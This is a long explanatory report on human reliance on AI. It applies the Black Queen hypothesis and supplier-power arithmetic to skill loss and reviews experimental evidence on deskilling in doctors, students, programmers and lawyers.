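Losing a skill can increase a supplier's power, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each use of a service is worth 100 to a customer, and doing the job themselves would take time and effort worth 60. A sole supplier can charge up to 60, because above that the customer would rather do the work. If the customer then stops practising, and doing the job themselves would now take time and effort worth 95, the supplier can charge up to 95 for the same service, which would reduce the customer's gain from 40 to 5.

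A supplier can charge no more than the lowest of three amounts: what the service is worth to the customer, what it would cost the customer to do the work itself, and what the best rival charges. If a rival offers the service for 15, the supplier can charge only about 15, no matter how much skill the customer has lost.

Letting the skill lapse may still be a reasonable choice. If doing the work costs a practiced customer 60 and the supplier first charges 20, the customer saves 40 per use, or 400 over ten uses. If the price then rises to 95, each use costs 35 more than doing the work would have cost had the customer stayed in practice, so it takes 12 uses at the higher price to cancel the savings. A customer who expects to need the service only a few more times would still expect to save money overall.

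The customer's ability to relearn the skill also limits the price. Suppose that 350 worth of practice would bring the customer's cost of doing the job back down to 60, and the customer expects to need it done 20 more times. The practice adds 17.5 to the cost of each job, so relearning is worthwhile if the supplier charges more than 77.5. To keep the customer, the supplier must stay below that price. But if relearning takes a year and the customer needs the service tomorrow, the supplier can charge up to 95 in the meantime.

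These figures are ceilings, and the actual price also depends on how much the supplier needs the customer. Suppose the service costs the supplier 10 to provide. If the two split the gain equally, the price would be 35 while the customer still has the skill and 52.5 after losing it. A supplier with a million customers loses very little if one leaves, so it can hold out for a price closer to the ceiling than a supplier with only one customer could.

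Emerson pointed out that people who depend on a supplier can try to correct the imbalance of power. They can learn to care less about what it supplies, find another source, or join with others who depend on it so that it has more to lose by refusing them. They can also give the supplier something it values, such as status, so that it comes to depend on them too. Bacteria can't plan any of this, but selection has produced similar arrangements in some of them, such as the strains that evolved to feed each other.

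### Six tests

The biological cases and Emerson's principle suggest six questions to ask about any supplier. The list is this report's own inference, and nobody has tested the questions together.

1. **Can the supplier withhold the benefit?** If it can't, it has no threat to make. Microbes that remove peroxide can't withhold clean water from a neighbour, but *Paramecium* seems able to ration nitrogen.
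2. **Does the supplier need the function itself?** A microbe that destroys peroxide for its own protection will continue whatever happens to its neighbours. A supplier that performs a function only for others can stop when that no longer pays.
3. **Are there independent suppliers?** The rival at 15 protected the customer better than the remains of their skill did. But if both suppliers relied on the same source, that source could raise the price for both, or fail and take both down.
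4. **Does the supplier need the dependent partner?** *Wolbachia* can't reproduce without the wasp's eggs, which gives it a reason not to reduce their number. It matters whether the supplier needs this particular partner or could easily replace it.
5. **Can the dependent partner resume the function in time?** An organism that has lost a gene may have no way back, and even a skill that someone could relearn is little help if the need is urgent. The partner also has to be free to leave, which the algae inside *Paramecium* often are not.
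6. **Can the dependent partner notice that the supply is getting worse?** A supplier can gain by lowering quality as well as by raising the price. If a service that was worth 100 is now worth only 70, a customer who still pays 60 for it has lost as much as if the price had risen to 90.

The first question comes before the others because a supplier that can't withhold or reduce the benefit has little bargaining power. The answers to the second and fourth questions can support different conclusions. A supplier that needs the function will keep performing it, but can still refuse to share the benefit if it is excludable. A supplier that needs its partner has a reason to share, but only while that need lasts.

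The sixth question affects how much the third and fifth matter. Someone who can't tell good work from bad has no reason to switch to a better supplier or start practising again, even if both would be easy. People who lose a skill can also become worse at judging the work, since judging it often takes some of the same knowledge as doing it. The customer in the example always knew what the service was worth. If that knowledge had faded along with the skill, a rival at 15 would still have kept the price down, but the customer could not have told which supplier was doing the job properly.

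## How well does the model fit people who rely on AI?

If we put skills in the place of genes, the Black Queen hypothesis becomes an argument about AI:

1. Skills take time and effort to learn and to keep.
2. AI supplies what those skills produce.
3. People who stop spending time on a skill gain an advantage over people who keep it up.
4. So people will go on losing skills until they depend on AI.

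Nobody seems to have applied the Black Queen hypothesis by name to people who rely on AI, but some papers make similar comparisons. *When Thinking Is Outsourced* (Mannaa, 2026) compares scientists who rely on AI to a bacterium that lost many of its genes after it moved inside a fungus. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) bases a mathematical model of lost human skills on *Buchnera*, a bacterium that lives inside aphids. Both bacteria may have lost many of their genes by chance, whereas the Black Queen hypothesis applies only when the loss is an advantage.

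The table pairs the parts of the biological model with their nearest human equivalents.

| Microbes | People and AI |
|---|---|
| Gene | Skill |
| Scarce nutrient used to perform the function | Time or wages spent on learning and practice |
| Natural selection | Competition between workers, firms or states |
| Helper | AI provider |
| Beneficiary | Person, organisation or society that has lost the skill |
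| Leaked benefit | The AI's answers and finished work |

### What does losing a skill save?

Skills take effort to keep. Frederik Anseel, dean of the UNSW Business School, argues in UNSW BusinessThink's *When AI gets smarter, do humans get dumber?* that reading comprehension, statistical analysis and clear writing weaken without practice.

But most of the saving comes from delegating a task, not from losing the skill. A doctor who lets AI read scans saves the same amount of time whether or not she can still read them herself. In *Prochlorococcus*, by contrast, losing the gene itself saves iron. A skill that fades after delegation is therefore more like a gene that decays because it is no longer needed than like adaptive gene loss.

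Losing a skill saves time if keeping it takes separate practice. If someone who works 40 hours a week would need two of them to stay in practice, giving up that practice saves 5% of their working time. This saving is *B* in the Black Queen equations, with time in place of iron. People save far more by never learning the skill, since training can take years. The argument is therefore strongest for skills that students skip and schools stop teaching.

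### Does AI supply everything the skill did?

Mannaa recalls that writing a single paragraph of a scientific article used to require reading dozens of papers and abandoning weak ideas. He thinks this is how scientists learned to think, so a researcher who gets the paragraph from AI may not gain the understanding that used to come with writing it. Similarly, the simulated *E. coli* that stopped making two amino acids also became worse at making other components they needed.

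He distinguishes AI from the software he used as a student to draw graphs and run statistics, which he says replaced only manual effort. One reader replied that slide rules and calculators had already replaced the mental effort of multiplying, and that people came to trust them. That is a reasonable objection to drawing a sharp line between AI and earlier tools, but it doesn't show that writing an argument is as safe to hand over as multiplication, because people use writing to work out what they think.

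Losing a by-product like this would be a drawback of delegation, but it may be hard to see. A bacterium short of an amino acid grows more slowly within hours, but a researcher with polished papers and a shallow grasp of the subject may do well for years, especially if employers reward the number of papers. Competition would then favour delegation even where people lose more by it than they gain.

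### Do people who delegate gain an advantage?

Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, simulated people who learn by copying the most skilled person around them. Most fall short of that person, but a few do better. People can use AI as a substitute, letting it produce most of the work, or as a complement, taking its advice but doing the work themselves. The simulation assumes that AI improves the typical result and makes results more alike, and that both effects are stronger with substitution. People then tend to adopt the habits of those who get better results. When everyone mixed freely, substitution displaced both complementary use and working without AI.

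Yet populations that used AI as a complement did better in the long run, overtaking the others after 18 generations of learning. Progress in the model comes from the rare learner who surpasses the person they copied, and substitution makes such learners rarer. From the model's equations, the best result in a group of *N* people rises in each generation by an average of about

*β*(ln *N* + 0.58) − *α*

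where *α* is how far a typical learner falls short and *β* is how widely results vary.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *N* is 100, *α* is 4 and *β* is 1. In the paper's main comparison, substitution halves both *α* and *β*, while complementary use cuts *α* by 20% and *β* by 5%. On average, a person who substitutes then ends up 1.7 points below the best person, and one who uses AI as a complement ends up 2.7 points below. Each individual does better by substituting, but the best result rises by only 0.6 points per generation in a group of substitute users, compared with 1.7 in a group of complement users.

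The same kind of conflict can arise among microbes, where what helps one cell can leave the population worse off. But the model's result is weak evidence that delegation is an advantage in real life, because Zhong and colleagues assume that advantage in the model. They also leave out the loss of skills, and the harm to the group in their model comes from everyone producing similar work.

### Does dependence follow?

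*Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?* (2025) describes how delegating to a machine could lead people to delegate more. A person can work something out from their surroundings, which takes mental effort, or ask a machine, which is easier but less likely to give a good answer. If they ask the machine, they get less practice at working things out, so it becomes harder and they ask the machine more often.

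Park and colleagues turn a loop like this into two equations. Human capability, *H*, and delegation, *D*, both run from 0 to 1:

d*H*/d*t* = *α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *βHD*

d*D*/d*t* = *D*(1 − *D*)[*γ*(*K* − *H*) + *δD*]

In the equation for *H*, people learn at rate *α* from the work they still do, and forget at rate *β* as they delegate. (These are not the *α* and *β* of the previous model.) The small number *ε* lets someone with no skill start learning. In the equation for *D*, delegation grows when the AI's capability, *K*, exceeds the person's own, and *γ* sets how strongly people respond to that gap. The *δ* term represents social pressure, which makes people delegate more when others do.

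When *K* is below 1, the equations have two stable outcomes. People either keep all their capability and delegate nothing, or delegate everything and keep no capability. When Park and colleagues simulated individuals with some random variation, average capability stayed above 0.80 while *K* was below 0.80, but fell to 0.59 at a *K* of 0.85 and 0.16 at 0.90. They call this the enrichment paradox because a better AI leaves people less capable.

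Park and colleagues estimate *K* by dividing AI's scores on four tests by those of human experts. On this measure, GPT-4 had passed the threshold by March 2023, with an average of 0.86. But a bar exam covers only part of what a lawyer does, so the date means little. The forgetting rates are also uncertain. Park and colleagues fitted the rates for education, endoscopy, spatial memory and aviation to a single observation each, and they acknowledge that this cannot test the model. They estimated another rate from 102 national results in the PISA school mathematics tests, across 15 countries, but used internet adoption as a proxy for delegation.

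The collapse also depends on what the equations leave out. In them, people learn only from work they have not delegated, so they cannot delegate a task and still practise it, and an AI cannot raise *H* by helping someone learn. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) allows AI to either improve or weaken human cognition. Dependence is therefore one possible result of using AI, and how people use it partly determines the result.

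### Skills pass between people by teaching

A bacterium that has lost a gene passes the loss on to its descendants, but a person who has forgotten all their statistics can have a daughter who becomes a statistician. People lose skills mainly because individuals stop practising them or because one generation does not teach them to the next.

Genetic evolution could in principle favour people who lack an ability that AI supplies. *Pan-Evo*, an article on the evolution of information, suggests that this could happen because large brains use a lot of energy and make birth more dangerous. But it says the change could take thousands of generations, since the relevant gene variants are usually rare and recessive.

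Teaching can stop much faster than that. A society could lose a skill within one working lifetime if nobody trained replacements, even if people without the skill had no more children than anyone else. Habits of delegation can also spread between unrelated people, as they do in the simulation by Zhong and colleagues. But anyone who still has the skill can teach it to a stranger.

### The provider can withhold AI

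An AI company can close an account, raise its prices or refuse to serve a whole country. This makes commercial AI excludable, unlike water that microbes have cleaned, and lets the provider use a customer's dependence as leverage.

The price also changes when delegation is worthwhile. For a microbe in the sea, the saving only has to exceed the harm from any shortage, *C*, but a customer's saving has to exceed *C* plus the price.

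Openly released models are more like a leaky good. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, the developer can't take them back. But running a large model takes expensive computers and electricity, and whoever controls those can still withhold them. The developer can also keep its next model closed. An open model therefore protects users against losing what they already have, but doesn't guarantee they will keep up with people who can pay for a better one.

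### The provider works for its customers

*Alteromonas* would destroy peroxide even if it were alone, whereas an AI company runs its service mainly because customers pay for it or are expected to. Providing the service is therefore closer to cooperation than to a by-product under the definition Hesse and O'Brien use, although trade is a more natural word for it.

Customers have some protection that *Prochlorococcus* lacks, because a provider has a reason to improve its service, while bacteria have no reason to remove more peroxide for the sake of their neighbours. But a provider can also drop a service that has stopped making money, however much some customers need it. A company that used the same AI in its own work would probably keep it running, but could still stop offering it to others.

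Hesse and O'Brien note that a Black Queen function must be a burden for the organism that might lose it, but may or may not be one for the helper. Reliance on AI is similar in this respect, since an answer that would take a person an hour may cost an AI provider very little.

### Nothing runs short

Microbes stop losing a function when beneficiaries have replaced so many helpers that the supply falls. The most important difference may be that the supply of help from AI doesn't fall as more people come to depend on it.

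People who rely on AI for a skill get it from a provider, not from other people who kept the skill. If another translator forgets her French, the supply of machine translation stays the same. If she becomes a paying customer, the supply may even grow, because the provider can spend her money on more computers. *C* can therefore stay low however many people have lost the skill. In this respect, people who use AI are less like *Prochlorococcus* than like the alga that came to need vitamin B12 in a flask where experimenters kept adding it.

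Park and colleagues make the same assumption without comparing it to the Black Queen case. In their equations, *K* stays fixed as *H* falls, so people's loss of skill never makes the AI worse.

Shortages can still happen if demand grows faster than providers can get chips or electricity. Prices may then rise or the service may slow down, and people who can do the work themselves will have an advantage. But high prices encourage providers to add capacity, which would remove that advantage.

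The loss of human skills would have a more lasting limit if AI could do only part of a job. Suppose it can handle 90 cases out of 100, and the other ten need an expert. As experts become rarer, those who remain can charge more, until it pays to learn the skill again. Rare helpers recover in a similar way in the Black Queen equations. However, this incentive to learn weakens as AI takes over more of those ten cases, and it may work too slowly. If training takes ten years, a shortage of experts that appears today will last for most of a decade.

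### One provider can replace many skills

A microbe may rely on one neighbour for iron and another for a vitamin, whereas a single AI system can write, translate, program and interpret medical images. A lineage that shoots the moon also performs many functions, but it is probably rare and uses a lot of resources, while an AI provider can serve millions of people at once.

Relying on one supplier for several skills can make failures rarer but more severe. Suppose someone relies on five suppliers for five skills, and each supplier fails independently 1% of the time. They will be without at least one skill about 4.9% of the time, but they will almost never lose all five together. If one supplier with the same failure rate provides all five, they will lose all of them 1% of the time and have all of them otherwise.

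A subscription that covers many skills can also make further losses more attractive. Suppose a subscription costs 20 a month and delegating one skill saves 15. The subscription isn't worth buying for that skill alone. Delegating a second skill that saves 15 brings the total saving to 30, which makes the subscription worth buying, and delegating a third then costs nothing extra. In microbes, one loss makes the next noticeably more attractive only if the saving is large. In the model by Park and colleagues, human skills collapse at a lower level of capability when AI covers more tasks.

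### People can see it coming

Natural selection does very little to prepare microbes for rare shortages, but people can plan for a failure that has never happened. Many already worry about dependence. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* reports a survey of US health-care workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses were concerned about losing skills through over-reliance on AI.

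People who worry about depending on AI may still rely on it if holding back puts them at a disadvantage. Mannaa advises trainees to write the first draft themselves and use AI only to polish it. But he expects dependence to grow if hiring, promotion and funding reward speed and volume. A scientist who follows his advice when her rivals don't may publish less than they do.

People can agree to limits that none of them would keep to alone. An employer can require staff to do some of the work themselves, and a profession can test everyone who wants to practise. Zhong and colleagues found that competition between groups could also favour complementary use if the boundaries between groups were strong. Strong boundaries matter because staff who move freely between firms will take with them the habits that benefit individuals most.

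### Who becomes dependent?

Anseel says his father could diagnose a fault in a car engine, whereas he himself breaks out in a cold sweat if asked to open the bonnet. He depends on mechanics, but society has not lost the skill. People depended on one another's skills long before AI existed, and specialisation is mostly a good thing. The dependence would be more serious if mechanics also stopped learning how engines work.

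An organisation can keep a skill that most of its members lose. For example, a hospital might use AI to read scans while only two of its 20 radiologists stay in practice at reading them without it. The other 18 couldn't do the work without AI, but during an outage the two could still read the most urgent scans, at a tenth of the hospital's former capacity. They could also teach the others.

Conversely, every member of a team may remember how to do their own part, while the organisation has lost the equipment and routines that joined the parts together. Communications of the ACM warns that AI may erode the capacity of organisations as well as reduce the value of individual expertise. A firm in this position could hire another firm to do the work. A whole society has fewer places to turn for help, and might have none if every firm had relied on the same AI.

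Training may be a better example of a Black Queen function than AI itself, though this is an inference that none of the works above make. Training beginners is expensive, and some of the benefit leaks because trained staff can leave for other firms. A firm that stops training saves money and hires people whom others have trained. Firms that keep training do so for their own benefit, since many of their trainees stay for a while. As fewer firms train, experienced staff become scarce and expensive, and training becomes profitable again. The microbial brake therefore has an equivalent here, but AI could weaken it by doing work that would otherwise go to experienced staff.

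### Could humans and AI become a single individual?

In the Black Queen model, helpers and beneficiaries remain separate organisms, however much one needs the other. The evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg argue in a 2025 PNAS opinion piece that growing interdependence could turn humans and AI into one evolutionary individual, on which natural selection acts as a unit. They make this argument in the opening paragraphs, which MindBlog's *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) reprints. Their main precedent is the complex cell, which began as a partnership between two microbes.

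The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) summarises the signs that Rainey and Hochberg see today: AI already influences people's choice of partners and careers, people and AI shape each other's behaviour, and people increasingly rely on AI for memory and decisions. Rainey and Hochberg imagine a future in which humans would provide reproduction and energy while AI handled information.

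Dependence alone would not be enough for selection to favour some combinations of human and AI over others. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argues that children must also inherit the interactions with AI that affect how well people survive and reproduce. His example is a society that requires people to carry AI devices and copies the algorithms from the parents' devices to the child's. He expects such selection to make humans and AI more dependent on each other.

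Today's AI does not meet that condition. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey describes current language models as systems that persist and change through retraining but do not reproduce. They may affect how humans evolve without combining with humans to form a new individual. He suggests that firms could meet the condition in another way. If a firm stored its knowledge and routines in AI that people could copy to start new firms, the new firms would resemble the old one, and competition could select among them.

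The version that runs through families faces a further difficulty, because selection needs differences between human–AI pairs. If most people use the same few models, and providers update them for everyone at once, many of those differences disappear. Human generations also take decades, so a child's inherited AI could be out of date long before the child grew up.

Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, adds that even an evolutionary individual need not have a single mind. A navigation system remains an external aid even for someone who can't find their way without it. To form a single mind, Shi argues, the person and the system would have to maintain and revise shared representations of events over time, and nobody has shown that humans and AI do this.

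Hochberg says that such a transition need not be threatening, because earlier losses of autonomy produced more complex and stable forms of life. But the parts of a stable whole can still fare badly. The microbe that became the mitochondrion lost most of its genes and came under the control of the cell's nucleus. In a newer paper, Rainey warns that humans could end up in the same position, even though they created AI, because selection would act on the combined system regardless of which part came first.

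## Are people losing skills that AI supplies?

There is now good evidence that people who let AI do their practice for them learn less. The evidence that AI makes people lose skills they already had is much weaker, and in some studies people did better unaided after a period of using AI.

These findings are easy to confuse because writers use "deskilling" for several different things. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, uses it only for the decline of a skill that someone already had, after AI has displaced the practice that maintained it. A student who never learned the skill hasn't lost it, though she may be just as unable to do the work. People can also defer to AI, accepting its answer when they could have worked one out themselves, a bit like a cell that has switched off a working gene.

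Even comparing the same person before and after using AI can mislead. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) instead proposes comparing how well people decide without AI after using it for a while with how well they would have decided by then if they had never used it. Suppose a trainee scores 40 on a test, practises with AI for a year and then scores 60 without it, but would have reached 70 by practising alone. Her score has risen by 20 points, but it is 10 points lower than it would have been if she had never used AI. This would count as deskilling under the paper's definition, although she can do everything she could do before. Nobody can observe the same trainee both ways, so researchers need a comparison group, ideally one picked at random.

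### Have doctors become worse at finding polyps?

The best-known evidence of decline comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after.

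Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 procedures, or 28.4%. Afterwards, the figure was 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but the true fall could be small.

Other doctors have disputed that this was a loss of skill. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists their objections. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. Budzyń and colleagues did not report how long the doctors took to withdraw the camera, which is when they do most of their looking. The number of adenomas per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly either. (The last point is weaker than it sounds, because advanced growths are rarer and a study of this size could easily miss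 a fall.)

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
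| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After the doctors lost access to it, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level. The less experienced group's apparent gain almost vanished once the researchers adjusted for which doctor performed each procedure. Three of that group's seven doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, so the other four contributed much more to the total.

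This is a useful null result, but it doesn't rule out a decline. All the doctors went through the phases in the same order, and the less experienced ones had gained about two years of experience by the end, which could have hidden a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

The two studies also differed in that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when they worked without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any decline may be temporary. They cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance when AI was on, so the Polish doctors may have got into the habit of searching the screen less thoroughly. That habit could develop even if the AI's marks did not help them find more polyps,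 as they apparently did not for the experienced doctors in Norway.

Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year observational study by Okumura and colleagues, in which adenoma detection without AI held steady after AI was introduced. The doctors who were already best at finding adenomas kept improving. As in Norway, gains from ordinary experience may have masked some loss of skill.

### Practising with an AI that gives the answers

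The evidence is stronger for people who are still learning, because researchers can randomly assign access to AI. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) did this with high school mathematics students in Turkey (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*). The study involved nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms, with four 90-minute sessions that covered around 15% of the term's curriculum (PsyPost, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*).

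One group practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4. A second used a version that, according to Knowledge at Wharton, drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers. The third had only textbooks and notes. Students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than the third group, but scored 17% lower on a later exam without AI. Bastani and colleagues think these students had used the chatbot as a "crutch".

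The students who got hints did not suffer this harm, but they did not learn more either. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that they solved 127% more practice problems than the students working alone but got about the same exam results. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have greatly overestimated how much the tutor helped them learn.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) found a similar effect among programmers, most of whom had years of experience. The study came from Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools. The 52 participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used, and half had a chatbot to help. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The chatbot group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research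 shows*.

The gap was largest on questions about debugging. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and probably learned by fixing them. The chatbot did not save a significant amount of time on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes on their exchanges with it.

People in the chatbot group used the chatbot in different ways. Four had it write all their code. They finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39%. Seven asked only about concepts, took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Two had it write code and then questioned it until they understood the result, and scored 86%. These groups are tiny. People also chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may simply have been more interested in learning.

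Shen and Tamkin also found it hard to keep a comparison group away from AI. In their first pilot, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without it used it anyway. Stricter instructions reduced this only to about 25%. For the main experiment they moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Online experiments that only ask people not to use AI may therefore understate its effects, because some of the comparison group will have used it too.

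The chatbot in this experiment ran on GPT-4o, and people had to ask it questions and copy from its answers. Shen and Tamkin expect programmers to learn even less from agents that write code with little prompting, because writing a question takes some thought.

### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 American adults for the three randomised experiments in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. Participants practised fractions or reading comprehension with or without GPT-5. The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning and gave everyone the same three questions.

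| Experiment | Correct after practising with AI | Correct after practising alone | Skipped after practising with AI | Skipped after practising alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first result is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with AI could solve three without knowing how to do fractions. When the researchers repeated the experiment, they gave everyone a short test before AI was available and used the scores to decide whom to exclude. The gap shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

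The people without AI had just worked through 11 problems of increasing difficulty, so they were probably in better practice. That is more likely than adults forgetting fractions in a quarter of an hour. Effort may also matter, because pay did not depend on correct answers and people who had got used to instant answers had little reason to keep trying.

In the repeat, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used it to get answers. They scored 11 points lower on the final questions than on the initial test, whereas people who had asked for hints scored 5 points higher. As in the programming experiment, people chose how to use the AI, so asking for answers may not have caused the drop. The researchers tested everyone straight away and don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days. They cite an earlier trial by Barcaui (2025) in which undergraduates who had done coursework with AI still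 performed worse later.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a related experiment that used logic puzzles and tested people without AI at the beginning and the end. People asked AI for help more often when asking was easier, and those who asked did worse afterwards. The paper links the weaker learning to help that replaced people's own reasoning, so counting how often someone uses AI may miss whether it is replacing theirs.

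### Millions of maths problems

A short experiment can measure learning, but only in a small group. Records of AI use cover millions of people, but *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that they don't show what those people learned. The paper does not treat the evidence so far as proof that AI is eroding learning at scale.

The closest thing to such evidence comes from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) compared the time students spent on word problems and graph problems over ten years. Students can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy out the answer, but a graph problem is much harder to give to a chatbot because they have to read a plot and manipulate it on the screen. If students were simply getting quicker or lazier, they should have spent less time on both kinds.

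The time students spent on graph problems stayed steady after ChatGPT's release. Relative to graph problems, time on word problems fell by 26.9% among college students over eleven quarters, 31.3% among high school students and 9% among middle school students. It did not change detectably among ten-year-olds, who are less likely to have had their own access to a chatbot. On placement tests, students also sped up on word problems, but only when unsupervised.

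To see whether students remembered less, Rismanchian and colleagues looked at 6,698 answers to questions that ALEKS had assigned at random in supervised tests. The odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. For a question that 60% of students used to get right, this would mean a fall to about 53%. In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85% by the same measure, as we would expect if students were getting answers from AI.

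A change in the curriculum or the student body seems unlikely to have produced this whole pattern. The size of the loss is much less certain, since the confidence interval for the fall in the odds runs from 2% to 44%. The study also did not measure AI use directly. Its study-time and retention figures come from separate datasets, so it cannot show that the students who rushed their practice were those who later got the questions wrong.

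In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) looked for similar effects among people who care a lot about a skill, following 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Yao could not see who used AI, so he or she relied on indirect signs, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. After ChatGPT's release, users who scored one standard deviation higher on these signs gained about 18 fewer rating points, roughly 6% of the average gain.

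Users who had also competed in elite contests that ban AI showed no clear effect. Among recent entrants to one of these contests, teams whose practice had shifted more towards the AI-like pattern scored somewhat higher, though the result fell just short of statistical significance. Yao thinks that the qualifying rounds screen out people who let AI replace their practice and admit those who use it to practise better. That is plausible, but the AI-like pattern may not come from AI use. Someone who keeps choosing easy problems will also solve them at the first attempt and improve slowly, even without AI. The shift in how people practised also did not clearly coincide with the release of ChatGPT or of GitHub's coding assistant.

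### People who did better afterwards

The best evidence that AI can build skill comes from a trial in which Autor and colleagues gave randomly chosen patent lawyers AI for three months. The trial's registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, describes the tasks as drafting parts of patents and critiquing existing drafts, with raters who did not know which lawyers had used AI. The Signal, a newsletter, reports that the trial covered 133 lawyers at 11 US firms. When all the lawyers then worked without AI, those who had been using it scored 0.32 standard deviations higher, enough to move a median lawyer to about the 63rd percentile.

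Senior lawyers accounted for the gain. Junior lawyers who had used AI did no better on average than juniors who had never had it, but Yao reports that more of them did either well or badly. Autor and colleagues think AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others. Three months of heavy AI help seems to have caused no decline in the seniors' skills, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that experts quickly lose the skills AI supplies.

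Yao also reports that when a call centre's AI assistant went down, staff who had been using it still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. Some of that speed may have come from ordinary experience, but the staff could still work without the assistant. In an older example, training with chess computers raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players. The computer replaced an opponent, so the players still had to do their own thinking.

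In an experiment that Daniel Schwarcz discusses in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, law students who had used AI to pull legal material together did better than the others when they later had to apply it without AI. When all the students then used AI to revise a memo, weak memos improved but strong ones got worse. According to Minnesota Law Magazine's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* (2026), the tasks were more structured than much real legal work, and the long-term effects are unknown.

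AI tutors designed for teaching have also done well in some trials. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) summarises several of them. Harvard physics students learned roughly twice as much from an AI tutor as from a well-designed class, as measured by a test taken immediately afterwards. In eleven Ghanaian schools, two sessions a week with an AI maths tutor on WhatsApp raised scores by about 0.36 standard deviations.

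Their own trial was much longer and found smaller gains. Over two school years, randomly chosen grades in 18 Tennessee middle schools used Khan Academy's exercises with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which coaches students without giving answers. Maths scores in those grades rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year compared with grades that had their usual remedial lessons. Oreopoulos and Low say this is about what the same exercises would have achieved without the tutor.

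Students rarely used Khanmigo. Nearly all of them tried it at least once, but the typical student sent it a message in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. The trial is therefore good evidence of what happens when a school simply makes an AI tutor available, but it provides little evidence of what students would learn if they talked to the tutor properly. In Turkey, the problem with the ordinary chatbot was that students used it too readily.

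Two smaller experiments suggest that the structure around an AI tool can help people learn. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026), AI seemed most useful when students had to keep practising until they got three answers in a row right, although the gains on a delayed test were only marginally significant. *AI Cosmos* (2026) reports that people learned 0.56 standard deviations more from an AI workspace built for learning than from a plain assistant. But plain assistants can reduce learning, so this result does not show that the workspace was better than having no AI.

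AI might also help by freeing time for people to learn something else, but these studies offer little evidence either way. The programmers learning Trio saved no significant time on average. The ALEKS students saved time on word problems, but they did not spend longer on each graph problem, and the data cannot show whether they used the saved time to study other subjects.

### Accepting the AI's answer

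A person can get worse results with AI without losing any skill. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes three experiments by Shaw and Nave, in which 1,372 people answered questions designed to have a tempting wrong answer. Some could consult an AI assistant whose accuracy the researchers varied. Good advice improved people's scores, but bad advice pushed them below the scores of people who had no AI. Consulting the AI also made people more confident, even when it had misled them.

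Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender". Since the experimenters decided who got which advice, the groups should have started out equally able, so some of the people who accepted a wrong answer would have got the question right on their own. Expertise does not fully protect against this. Yao cites a study in which both experienced radiologists and novice doctors made more wrong diagnoses with incorrect AI advice than with no advice. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate.

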